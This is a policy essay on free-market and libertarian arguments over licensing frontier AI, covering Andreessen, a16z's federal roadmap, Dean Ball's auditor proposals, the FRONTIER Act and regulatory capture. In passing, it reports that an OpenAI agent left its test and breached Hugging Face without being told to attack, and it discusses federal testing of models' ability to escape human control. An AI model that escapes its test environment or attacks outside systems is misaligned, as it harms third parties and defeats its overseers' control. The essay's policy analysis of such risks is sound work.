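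The toaster comparison doesn't address what most of the critics fear, which is that a very capable system could do great damage while pursuing an objective. A system needs neither life nor a survival instinct to do that, just as a chess program can take your queen without being alive or wanting anything. The breach of Hugging Face is a small example, because OpenAI had not meant its agent to attack anyone. The breach fell far short of extinction, but it is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's assurance that people control AI like any other technology.

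His demand for a testable hypothesis was fairer, especially in 2023. His firm has since partly met it by proposing that a federal office test models for the ability to evade human control. Such a test can show whether a model could escape supervision, but not how likely it is to try.

Andreessen answers the other fears in the essay more conventionally. On jobs, he makes the standard economic argument that the amount of work is not fixed, because machines lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and new jobs appear. He expects rules against harmful output to grow without limit, as he thinks they did on social media. He fully accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but his remedy is to enforce existing criminal law and use AI for defence.

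He adds that only a totalitarian government could stop AI from spreading, because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and published code. This is a good argument against banning AI but a poor one against licensing frontier developers, since officials could easily find the few companies that can afford to train frontier models.

### Effective accelerationism

Some of the manifesto's language comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. The founders of e/acc wrote under pseudonyms such as Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They argued that markets and technology evolve much as living things do, that civilisation tends to capture ever more energy, and that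 people should speed this up instead of trying to control it centrally. Some of them did not mind if machines eventually replaced humans, whereas Andreessen insists that the machines work for people. He still lists Jezos among his "patron saints", beside Hayek and Adam Smith, and says he believes in accelerationism, by which he means the deliberate propulsion of technology. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has since proposed a more cautious version of techno-optimism.

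### An argument that welcomes the state

Andreessen agrees with the think tanks on much. He cites Hayek on the ignorance of central planners, distrusts credentialed experts and calls the precautionary principle deeply immoral. But Cato's writers start from limits on what government may do, while Andreessen starts from how much technology a society produces and welcomes government help. The June essay ends with a plan for companies, scientists and governments to make Western AI dominant worldwide, including in China. The manifesto praises President Nixon's Project Independence, which Andreessen describes as a plan to build 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000. A strict libertarian would object to such a plan if taxpayers had to fund it.

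Marc Andreessen says that techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto names bureaucracy and the precautionary principle as enemies, so it is hard to see how it could not be political.

Evidence can weaken an argument from growth more easily than an argument from liberty. Someone who thinks the state has no right to demand permits will oppose them even if they work, but a techno-optimist ought to support a rule that made technology advance faster over the long run. Some safety rules might do so by preventing a disaster that would turn the public against AI, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island arguably turned Americans against nuclear power. Andreessen's manifesto does not allow for this possibility. He blames the precautionary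 principle for the failure to build more reactors and wants to abandon it altogether, whereas Thierer would keep it for some catastrophic threats.

### Little Tech and the nine pillars

In July 2024 Andreessen Horowitz announced its Little Tech agenda, a set of policies for start-ups. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at the firm, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, explained the agenda in the firm's September 2025 podcast episode *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. McCune argued that five people in a garage cannot comply with rules that suit a company with a thousand compliance staff. Perault said that many of the start-ups the firm backs have no general counsel, let alone someone to follow bills in fifty states. The firm argues in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that if a state law forces such a company to change its product, the company has to take engineers away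 from building it.

Perault also objected when officials told him not to worry about a rule because it would cover only three or five companies. The firm wants many companies at the frontier, so a small number does not reassure it. This is a reasonable fear about where the market might go, but it does not show that such a rule would burden today's start-ups, few of which are anywhere near training a frontier model.

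*The Precautionary Empire* (McCune 2025) sometimes blurs the distinction between businesses that a frontier law would cover and those it wouldn't. It defends technology founders by pointing out that entrepreneurs and small businesses provide 46.4% of private-sector jobs, but most of those jobs are in businesses that no frontier law would cover.

The firm's fullest programme is a federal roadmap of 17 December 2025. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, urge Congress to act and warn that inaction would leave the market more concentrated. They organise their proposals under nine pillars:

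| Pillar | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Harmful uses | Apply criminal, civil rights, consumer and antitrust law to AI, and fund the agencies that enforce it |
| Children | Require parental consent under 13, and give parents of teenagers more control |
| Cyber and national security | Have a federal office test dangerous capabilities, and let AI companies share information about cybercrime |
| Transparency | Require a short public fact sheet from developers of base models |
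| Federal and state roles | Leave model development to Congress and harmful uses largely to the states |
| Workers and students | Pay for retraining, apprenticeships and AI education in schools |
| Infrastructure | Set up a public institute that offers computing power and data, and increase energy supply |
| Research | Fund basic research, including high-risk projects |
| Government services | Make every federal agency plan its own use of AI |

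Four of the nine involve public spending or public support for AI, which few libertarians would include in their own programme. They also depart from the June 2023 essay, in which Andreessen said that the government should neither protect big companies from start-ups nor assist the start-ups. By the end of 2025 his firm wanted a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give start-ups access to computing power, data and software.

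The roadmap also contains more regulation than the firm's reputation suggests. Perault complained on the podcast that 99.9% of the people he meets think it wants none, because they hear the slogan "regulate use, do not regulate development" as "do not regulate". In fact the firm accepts a duty on developers themselves. Under the transparency pillar, the developer of a base model, which other companies can build on, would have to disclose:

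- who built the model
- when it came out and what period its training data covers
- what it is for, and what kinds of input and output it handles
- which languages it supports
- its licence or terms of service

Less powerful models would be exempt, and nobody would have to reveal trade secrets.

This is a real rule but a very light one, and none of its five items concerns safety. California already makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so if the fact sheet replaced state law, the public would learn less than it does now. The firm defends its short list on grounds of cost and usefulness. According to Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025), the firm calls complying with mandated disclosure "extraordinarily expensive" for start-ups and argues that heavy mandates could breach the First Amendment. The cost argument is strong for a new company,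 but California's heaviest duties fall on large developers, for which it is weak.

The national-security pillar of a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* goes further. A technical federal office would identify, test and measure models' abilities to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, or to escape human control. In 2023, Andreessen had put "existential risk" and "risk management" on his list of bad ideas. The roadmap does not specify whether developers would have to hand over their models or what would happen if a model did badly in the tests, the two points at the center of most of the dispute about licensing.

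Under the same pillar, the firm accepts that AI could let far more groups attack critical infrastructure, but claims that AI creates no additional risk because it also strengthens defenders. This is doubtful, since it would follow only if the two effects were equal and arrived together. A small hospital may take months to install a patch for a flaw that an attacker can exploit in a day. The pillar's proposals are sensible, and include antitrust exceptions so that AI companies can warn one another about criminals.

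The firm has not disowned its earlier rhetoric. On 1 January 2026 it re-released *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), in which the founders discuss the essay. It continued to stress competition after the incidents of the summer. On 20 July, as governments considered new restrictions on frontier models, it published *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The interview covers open-source safety and government oversight, and Delangue argues that the industry needs competition, not consolidation.

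More competition would reduce dependence on any one developer, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agent from leaving its test. The federal testing in the roadmap might have helped more, provided it covered models before release.

### "We lose to China"

Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. In the June essay he says that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to export it to other countries. He proposes the strategy he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War, "We win, they lose." In 2025 McCune applied the argument about China to licensing. He said that if the United States had regulated AI as it regulates nuclear power, it would have lost the medical advances and then lost to China.

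Rivalry with China is a good argument against a particular rule only if the American lead is small enough to lose, the rule slows American developers, and Chinese developers don't slow down with them.

The American lead does seem fairly small. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. Such estimates depend on benchmarks, which can overstate the ability of a model tuned for them, and they do not measure how widely companies or armies use AI. Still, long delays could erode a seven-month lead.

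A rule's effect on the American lead over China depends on what it delays. Suppose a review holds back the release of every American model for three months while developers keep training the next one. The lead in public products would fall from seven months to four and stay there. The lead in military use need not fall at all, because the government could use a model during the review. A rule that slowed research would be more serious. If American progress ran 10% slower and Chinese progress did not change, the seven-month lead would disappear in 70 months, or just under six years. Publishing a safety report would probably take days or weeks of staff time, so the China argument has little force against requiring one.

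McCune cites the nuclear industry as evidence that a licence would do lasting damage. He says the industry has built two or three new plants in the 50 years since the United States set up its present regulator. The regulator deserves some of the blame, but American utilities ordered most of their reactors before then, and those needed federal licences too. Orders collapsed in the 1970s partly because demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive. China also licenses its reactors, and it is building more of them than any other country. Licensing therefore does not rule out rapid construction, though a slow or hostile agency can make building much more expensive.

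Chinese AI companies are a closer comparison, because their government reviews many of their services before launch and they have still stayed within months of the American frontier. Political content is a central concern of those reviews, so they differ from a test for dangerous capabilities, and the companies might have done even better without them. Even so, it is hard to argue that any form of pre-approval must make a country lose the race when its rival already has one.

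It is also unclear whether China would keep its pace if America slowed down. Chinese developers learn from American research and products, and American developers increasingly learn from theirs. On the podcast, the host Erik Torenberg said the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that China has the technology anyway, and McCune agreed that nobody could lock it down. That is a good reason not to ban open-source models to keep them from China. It also weakens the case for American speed, because if ideas spread this quickly between the two countries, faster American progress speeds up Chinese progress too.

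No one has directly measured how licensing would affect the gap between the United States and China, because the United States has never licensed AI. The argument from rivalry with China justifies keeping reviews short and leaving research unregulated. To justify having no reviews at all, its proponents would also have to show that a dangerous model is less of a threat to Americans when an American company builds it.

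### The firm's money

Although Andreessen Horowitz speaks for Little Tech, it has invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, as well as in younger developers such as Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Andreessen joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2008. The firm does not hide its stake. McCune joked that telling lawmakers the firm's interests match the country's sounds like "pitching my book".

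He and Perault counter that the firm's funds run for ten years or more, so it would lose money if unsafe products ruined the market. This is partly true, but a venture fund can lose only what it put into a company, while one great success can return that sum many times over. The fund therefore has reason to accept risks that would be too high for the people who would bear the rest of the damage.

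The firm helped to launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its other main backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which is too large to count as Little Tech, and his wife Anna. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million across the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million.

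The network claimed primary wins in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. It also pledged to spend millions against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, and he lost his House primary. But the network's money does not go only to opponents of regulation. In May the network backed Representative Jay Obernolte, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Two months later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend a model in an emergency.

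November was harder. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, drawing on a report by WIRED, says that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost:

- Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost with 46.5% of the vote, after more than $2 million of support. A closely linked group, Building the Future, spent a further $4.8 million on the race.
- Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana lost House races in which the network had spent over $500,000 on each of them.
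- Dozens of other candidates won, but the network had put most of its money into people who already expected to win.

In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. That does not prove the money backfired, because Democrats were winning almost everywhere that night. Brockman had already withdrawn a further $25 million in September.

Supporters of stricter rules also have money. Public First, a network with ties to Anthropic, spent more than $1.6 million on one North Carolina primary. McCune claimed in 2025 that AI safety advocates had outspent the industry many times over during the previous decade. That may have been true then, but it is harder to argue now that two men have given $116 million to the industry's side.

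The firm's interest in the outcome does not refute its arguments. Whether a licence would make the United States lose its lead does not depend on who says so, and readers can check the reasoning and evidence themselves. The firm's interest matters more when they can't. Perault's account of what compliance costs the start-ups he works with rests partly on his word, so it needs support from someone who does not gain from the answer. Andreessen should apply the same standard to the researchers he dismisses because they are paid to study AI risk. He concedes in the June essay that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

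## Market-minded writers who accept some frontier rules

Some opponents of licensing share the think tanks' distrust of government but expect frontier models to create dangers that markets and courts would handle badly. They want rules that constrain the largest developers without letting officials choose which models the public may use.

Dean Ball has worked out this position in the most detail. He spent five months in the White House in 2025 as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours. He later wrote as a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. In June 2026 he said he would join OpenAI, a move he discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

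### A libertarian case for one kind of rule

In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball calls himself a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy." He regards the state as a tragic necessity and thinks almost every idea in AI policy is bad. He opposes new laws on algorithmic discrimination and pricing, official rules against misinformation, taxes to protect jobs from AI, and any pause in development. He also objects to juries second-guessing how companies design their algorithms. Like Thierer, he expects existing law to deal with most problems, though he says much of it is terrible.

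His one exception is catastrophic risk, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing advanced AI. He doubts that AI itself will try to kill or enslave anyone. His definition seems too narrow after the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody had told the agent to attack a real company.

Ball points out that states exist in large part to defend people against mass death, which few libertarians would dispute. His economic argument is more useful because it explains why companies would not prevent a catastrophe on their own. He imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage while the company is worth $800 billion. The victims could recover at most 16% of their losses from the company.

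If the chance of such an attack is 1%, the expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $8 billion. The company therefore has no financial reason to spend $10 billion on a safeguard that would remove the danger. Ball goes too far when he says that companies have little incentive to avoid catastrophes, since $8 billion is a lot of money, but the incentive is still far too small.

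He also argues that the state will intervene whatever libertarians say. He expects national-security agencies to try to keep the best frontier models for themselves once they understand what the models can do, an outcome he calls the ultimate dystopia. He thinks libertarians who deny the risk only delay intervention a little, and would do better to help define the state's role while it is still small.

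Events have partly supported his view. Some officials and allies of the administration had spent a year playing down catastrophic risk, and the government suspended Fable 5 anyway, though that doesn't prove an earlier law would have restrained the government. Marc Andreessen has blamed the people who warned about AI for provoking the response, while Ball thinks progress in AI provoked it. Ball is probably right. When Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve urgently summoned the heads of banks.

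### Ball's programme of June 2026

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball rejects an FDA-style licence because the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency, and because both the industry and its enemies would put pressure on that agency. He thinks nationalisation would be even worse, because foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers and a military project might be unable to employ them. But he also disagrees with Thierer about using the internet as a precedent, saying that light regulation worked well there but AI is different.

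His objection to central control is partly Hayekian. In the interview about OpenAI, he describes society as an information-processing system in which everyone works out at the same time how to handle each new capability. He argues that a small group of officials with little context would do this badly.

Ball turned these views into proposals in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which covers the next 6 to 18 months. He would start from the safety frameworks that the leading developers already write, and would have Congress adopt the state laws that make developers publish them. A published framework does not show whether the company follows it, so he wants private auditors to check this and to examine how developers use their own models to build better ones. He would regulate the company rather than each model, partly because some of the riskiest use may happen inside the company.

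Ball prefers private auditors because they could buy computing power quickly and pay experts far more than a government agency can. They would also be freer to invent new methods, such as continuous audits by AI. Foreign governments might trust them more than they would trust an American agency, which could spare developers some duplicate regulation abroad.

The government would license the auditors, perhaps separately for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. It could make certification compulsory, or reward certified developers with government contracts or protection from some lawsuits. Ball expects insurers and large customers to avoid uncertified developers in any case. Protection from lawsuits is an odd reward, since he argues that lawsuits already deter catastrophes too weakly. It would make more sense if it covered only smaller harms.

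A more serious problem, which Khan also found in OpenAI's blueprint, is that the auditor would check a company only against the company's own framework. Ball accepts this criticism but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that auditors working closely with them could learn enough to agree on best practices. That may be the best anyone can do at first, but until common standards exist, every developer has a reason to promise less.

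OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support the broad idea, and Ball is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes it. But he began writing about private auditors 18 months before the June essay, so neither his White House post nor his new job explains his view.

### How private verification works

The idea goes back to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed for AI in 2019 and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that government agencies have democratic authority but too little technical skill, while companies that regulate themselves have the skill but not the authority. Their answer was to let private regulators compete for clients under government supervision. It works roughly as follows:

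1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, without prescribing how to reach it.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that they are independent and that their methods can achieve the outcome.
3. Each developer has to hire one of the licensed organisations and give it access to its models, records and staff.
4. The organisation examines the developer, asks for changes and reports to the government.
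5. The government checks the organisation's work and can take away its licence.

The government therefore licenses the assessor rather than the model. Competition should reward assessors who find cheaper and better methods, and the threat of losing their licence should stop them from competing by being lenient.

Fathom calls these assessors independent verification organisations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written for the Washington Examiner by a writer from Fathom, dates the model to a decade ago. Hadfield made the general case for private regulators at about that time, in her book *Rules for a Flat World* (2016).

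Regulatory markets work best when the government can measure outcomes. With self-driving cars, it could count crashes per mile and dismiss a private regulator whose clients crash too often. Engineered epidemics are too rare to measure this way, and dismissing a private regulator after the first one would come too late to prevent the harm. For frontier risks, officials would have to judge a private regulator's methods instead, which takes some of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark thought governments lacked.

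### The FRONTIER Act

The fullest attempt to put this into law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed the bill still in committee in September, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. It divides developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
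|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time it launches, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
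| Very large frontier developer | Those that also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which must report at least every six months |

Larger developers would also have to meet the duties of the smaller ones. A company enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A research company that sells nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, even if it spent $20 billion and the models it used internally were as dangerous as any other company's.

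In the middle tier, the yearly auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own framework. In the top tier, the licensed assessor must also judge whether the framework is good enough, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. These top-tier requirements go beyond Ball's starting point and address much of the objection that companies would write their own rules.

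Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Free-market writers have long asked for benefit-cost tests, but this one is too easy to pass. Suppose again that a model brings benefits of $24 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model passes, even if a $1 billion safeguard would halve the risk and reduce the expected damage by $10 billion. A better test would assess whether each extra precaution is worth its cost.

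If the assessor finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the assessor then has a week to say whether that is adequate. An assessor that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Commerce Department must revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor verified later fall short, unless the assessor had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

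Assessors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A company that lost its data in a cyberattack could not sue the assessor even if the assessor had lied about the model.

Developers would not need approval before a launch, but the Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and in an urgent case the Secretary could issue one without warning. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would conduct it. At this stage, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court. Anyone who deliberately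 broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

These are strong powers for a bill that market-minded writers support. Ball says developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, so 45 days without a court hearing could be very expensive. In return, the bill would bar everyone in the federal government, including the President, from restricting a frontier model in any other way on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That fits Ball's political argument well because it gives the state a defined power and rules out improvised ones, though an administration could still claim to be acting for some other reason.

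Ball's former colleague King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, calls the act the most promising proposal so far because it does not fix detailed technical standards in law. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, objects that the bill creates the official who would run the system in a single line of its definitions and provides no money beyond registration fees.

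The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules, objects that this ban has no expiry date. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft Great American AI Act of June the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override state law.

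### Cato's reservations

The Cato Institute (2026) also commented on the June draft, which contained an earlier version of the system of licensed assessors. It was glad that Congress was acting, since it considers a national framework for AI to be Congress's constitutional job, but it feared that the system would push developers to suppress lawful speech. Assessors would have reasons to audit aggressively, developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day per violation, and voluntary official standards could become compulsory in practice. A developer might then make its model refuse a biology student's question about how viruses enter cells, preferring to annoy one user rather than risk a bad report.

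Cato asked Congress to make the standards content-neutral and to limit them to listed catastrophic harms. The FRONTIER Act does part of this by listing the harms that count and excluding information already public in a similar form. However, assessors can lose their licence for being too lenient but not for being too cautious, which is much the same bias that Seidman found at the FDA. Developers could respond by switching to a less cautious assessor, which would protect speech but also reward leniency about real dangers.

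Juan Londono reviewed two other proposals for Cato in October. One of them, Senator Cantwell's framework, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards for models capable of catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk. Besides the audits before release, government and independent experts would test the models continuously. Whether the audits amount to pre-approval depends on what happens to a model whose developer fails one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) liked that the framework relies on the institute's standards but regretted that it does nothing about conflicting state laws. His view matters more since the election because Cantwell may chair the Commerce Committee next year.

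He was warmer about the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The document has no legal force, though The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its statement that turning the steps into law "may make sense" later.

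Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, praised the commitment for letting companies choose auditors who need no government licence, but thought the government's own role remained unclear. The lack of licensing gives officials less power to use auditors against companies or speech they dislike, but it also means nobody can disqualify a bad auditor or make a company keep a good one.

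### Captured assessors and weak audits

The best evidence on whether paid assessors tell the truth comes from pollution audits rather than AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less.

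The FRONTIER Act follows only part of this example. The department could order a second assessment to check the first, and a separate government office would report every year on whether assessors were independent of the industry. But developers would still choose their assessors. Very few companies would fall into the top tier, so assessors would have fewer potential clients than the pollution auditors, who had many factories to work for. An assessor with three clients paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left.

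Experts may also move between assessors and developers, as accountants do, because so few people understand frontier models. Government inspectors may be tempted to work for developers too, so this is not a reason to prefer a state agency. Randomly assigning assessors would address the more direct problem of developers choosing their own, without requiring officials to judge any models.

Critics who think private audits are too weak have a good case for the next few years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no independent market for such audits exists yet, so the government should do the work first, hand it over gradually, and keep the power to act when private assessors fail. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models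 at scale. That weakens the case for starting with the government, especially since Ball says CAISI's staff spent much of the spring under orders to stop work.

Some in the industry hold the opposite view. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint that the June draft's auditing regime was "aggressive".

The first report might not arrive until about two years after the bill became law. The department would have 180 days to write its rules, and a very large developer would have a year to hire an assessor after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. If the department licensed none, the duty to hire an assessor would never begin, so an administration that disliked the system could leave it unused.

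Even a good assessor could not stop a launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the bill leaves the decision to release with companies that have strong reasons to release risky models. The emergency power reduces the problem, because the Secretary could act on an assessor's warning before release. But the bill does not require the assessor to examine each new model before launch, so a developer could irreversibly publish a model's weights between two reports.

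### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, agreed with Marc Andreessen in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) that technology has done enormous good and that slowing it usually does harm. But he thought AI might be an exception because it could cause human extinction. He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He called this d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for defensive but also for decentralised and democratic.

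This fits free-market thinking in one way, since nobody needs permission to build an air filter. But people who install one also protect others who haven't paid for it, so the market will probably supply too few. A strict libertarian would have to accept that government should fund some of this defence, as Andreessen Horowitz already does for AI research.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if defence was not enough. He would try legal liability first. If that seemed too weak, he was willing to consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large-scale AI chips would need weekly authorisation from three international bodies, which would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not punish one company and spare its rival.

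That feature answers the common libertarian objection that licensing officials will favour some companies over others. It would also make the pause much more disruptive than a three-month review, which delays a single model. Buterin's pause would halt most large-scale AI work everywhere, including work on defence, and the United States and China would have to agree on the chips beforehand.

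## Does licensing protect the largest companies?

Opponents of licensing often argue that it would help the companies legislators want to control. If developers need a permit, they say, the largest will get one and smaller rivals will give up, leaving the public with fewer models at higher prices. Economists call such an obstacle a barrier to entry. In regulatory capture, regulated firms come to steer regulation to their own advantage, often by raising such barriers.

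### Doctors and bootleggers

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman distinguished three ways to control an occupation. Under registration, practitioners put their names on an official list. Under certification, somebody vouches for qualified practitioners, but anyone may practise. Under licensure, only licence-holders may practise. He argued that registration tends to grow into certification and certification into licensure, because practitioners care much more about the rules than their customers do.

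His main example was medicine. American states licensed only graduates of approved medical schools, and in nearly every state the list of approved schools was the same as the American Medical Association's. In the 1930s a council of the association wrote to the schools saying they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake. Many doctors fled Germany and Austria after 1933, but the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors to practice in the next five years than in the previous five.

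Friedman thought many doctors sincerely wanted high standards and overlooked the patients who would then get no doctor at all. He did not accuse them of plotting to raise their incomes. The same thing could happen in AI. Most of the people best qualified to write safety tests for frontier models work for frontier developers or once did. If they are accustomed to having fifty specialists attack a model for months before launch, they may come to see that as the minimum for a responsible company.

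Friedman preferred certification because customers could still choose someone without a certificate. That makes sense when the customer bears the risk, but the victims of an engineered epidemic would have no say in which model the attacker used. Friedman acknowledged this problem earlier in the chapter, where his simplest example of a real case for licensure is an incompetent physician who starts an epidemic, though he thought supporters of actual licensing laws mostly relied on other arguments. His history of medicine gives good reason to expect that an AI licence would be abused, but his principles do not rule one out.

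George Stigler, Friedman's colleague at Chicago, generalized the argument in 1971, claiming that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers now associate it with him. For example, suppose a rule adds $10 a year to the price of an AI subscription for 50 million customers. Three companies would share an extra $500 million a year and could afford many lobbyists, but $10 is too little for any customer to spend a day in Washington opposing the rule.

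Stigler's admirers now make more modest claims. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that private interests distort regulation but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Peltzman, whose drug study was discussed earlier, thinks that even a worthwhile safety rule can favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). One of his examples is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law, whose costs drove out many smaller banks.

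The banking example needs care because interest rates and the economy also changed after 2008. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), by Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimates that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of the decline in new banks even without new regulation.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how moral arguments for a regulation can conceal the self-interest of some of its supporters. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable argument for the laws. Bootleggers supported them too, because they made money when the legal shops were shut.

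Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in 2023, using Prohibition instead of Sunday closing. He argued that people with genuine fears about AI were providing cover for large companies that wanted a "government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). A spokesperson for his firm declined to say which companies he meant. Even if he was right about the companies' motives, the people with fears about AI might still be right about the risks, just as the Baptists might have been right about alcohol. Yandle's theory helps predict who will support a law, but legislators also need to know what the law would do.

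### How a permit could keep rivals out

The simplest barrier is a cost that does not depend on a company's size. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. The table shows the effect with and without an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |
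| $600 million | 0.8% of revenue | 0.8% of revenue |
| $10 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |

The rule would probably close the smallest company if there were no exemption. The exemption shifts the heaviest burden to a company that has just grown past the limit. If such a company's revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million, its new compliance bill is $5 million, a quarter of the added revenue. That would hurt the company but not close it, and a legislature could soften the effect by phasing the duties in.

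Published estimates for disclosure laws are well below $5 million. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE bill. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. Economists working for California assumed roughly $101 an hour for lawyers in a different estimate. At that rate, the highest figure comes to about $284,000, or 0.06% of $500 million. These hours are language models' guesses rather than measurements, and they concern a version of the bill that required regular outside audits, which the final Act does not.

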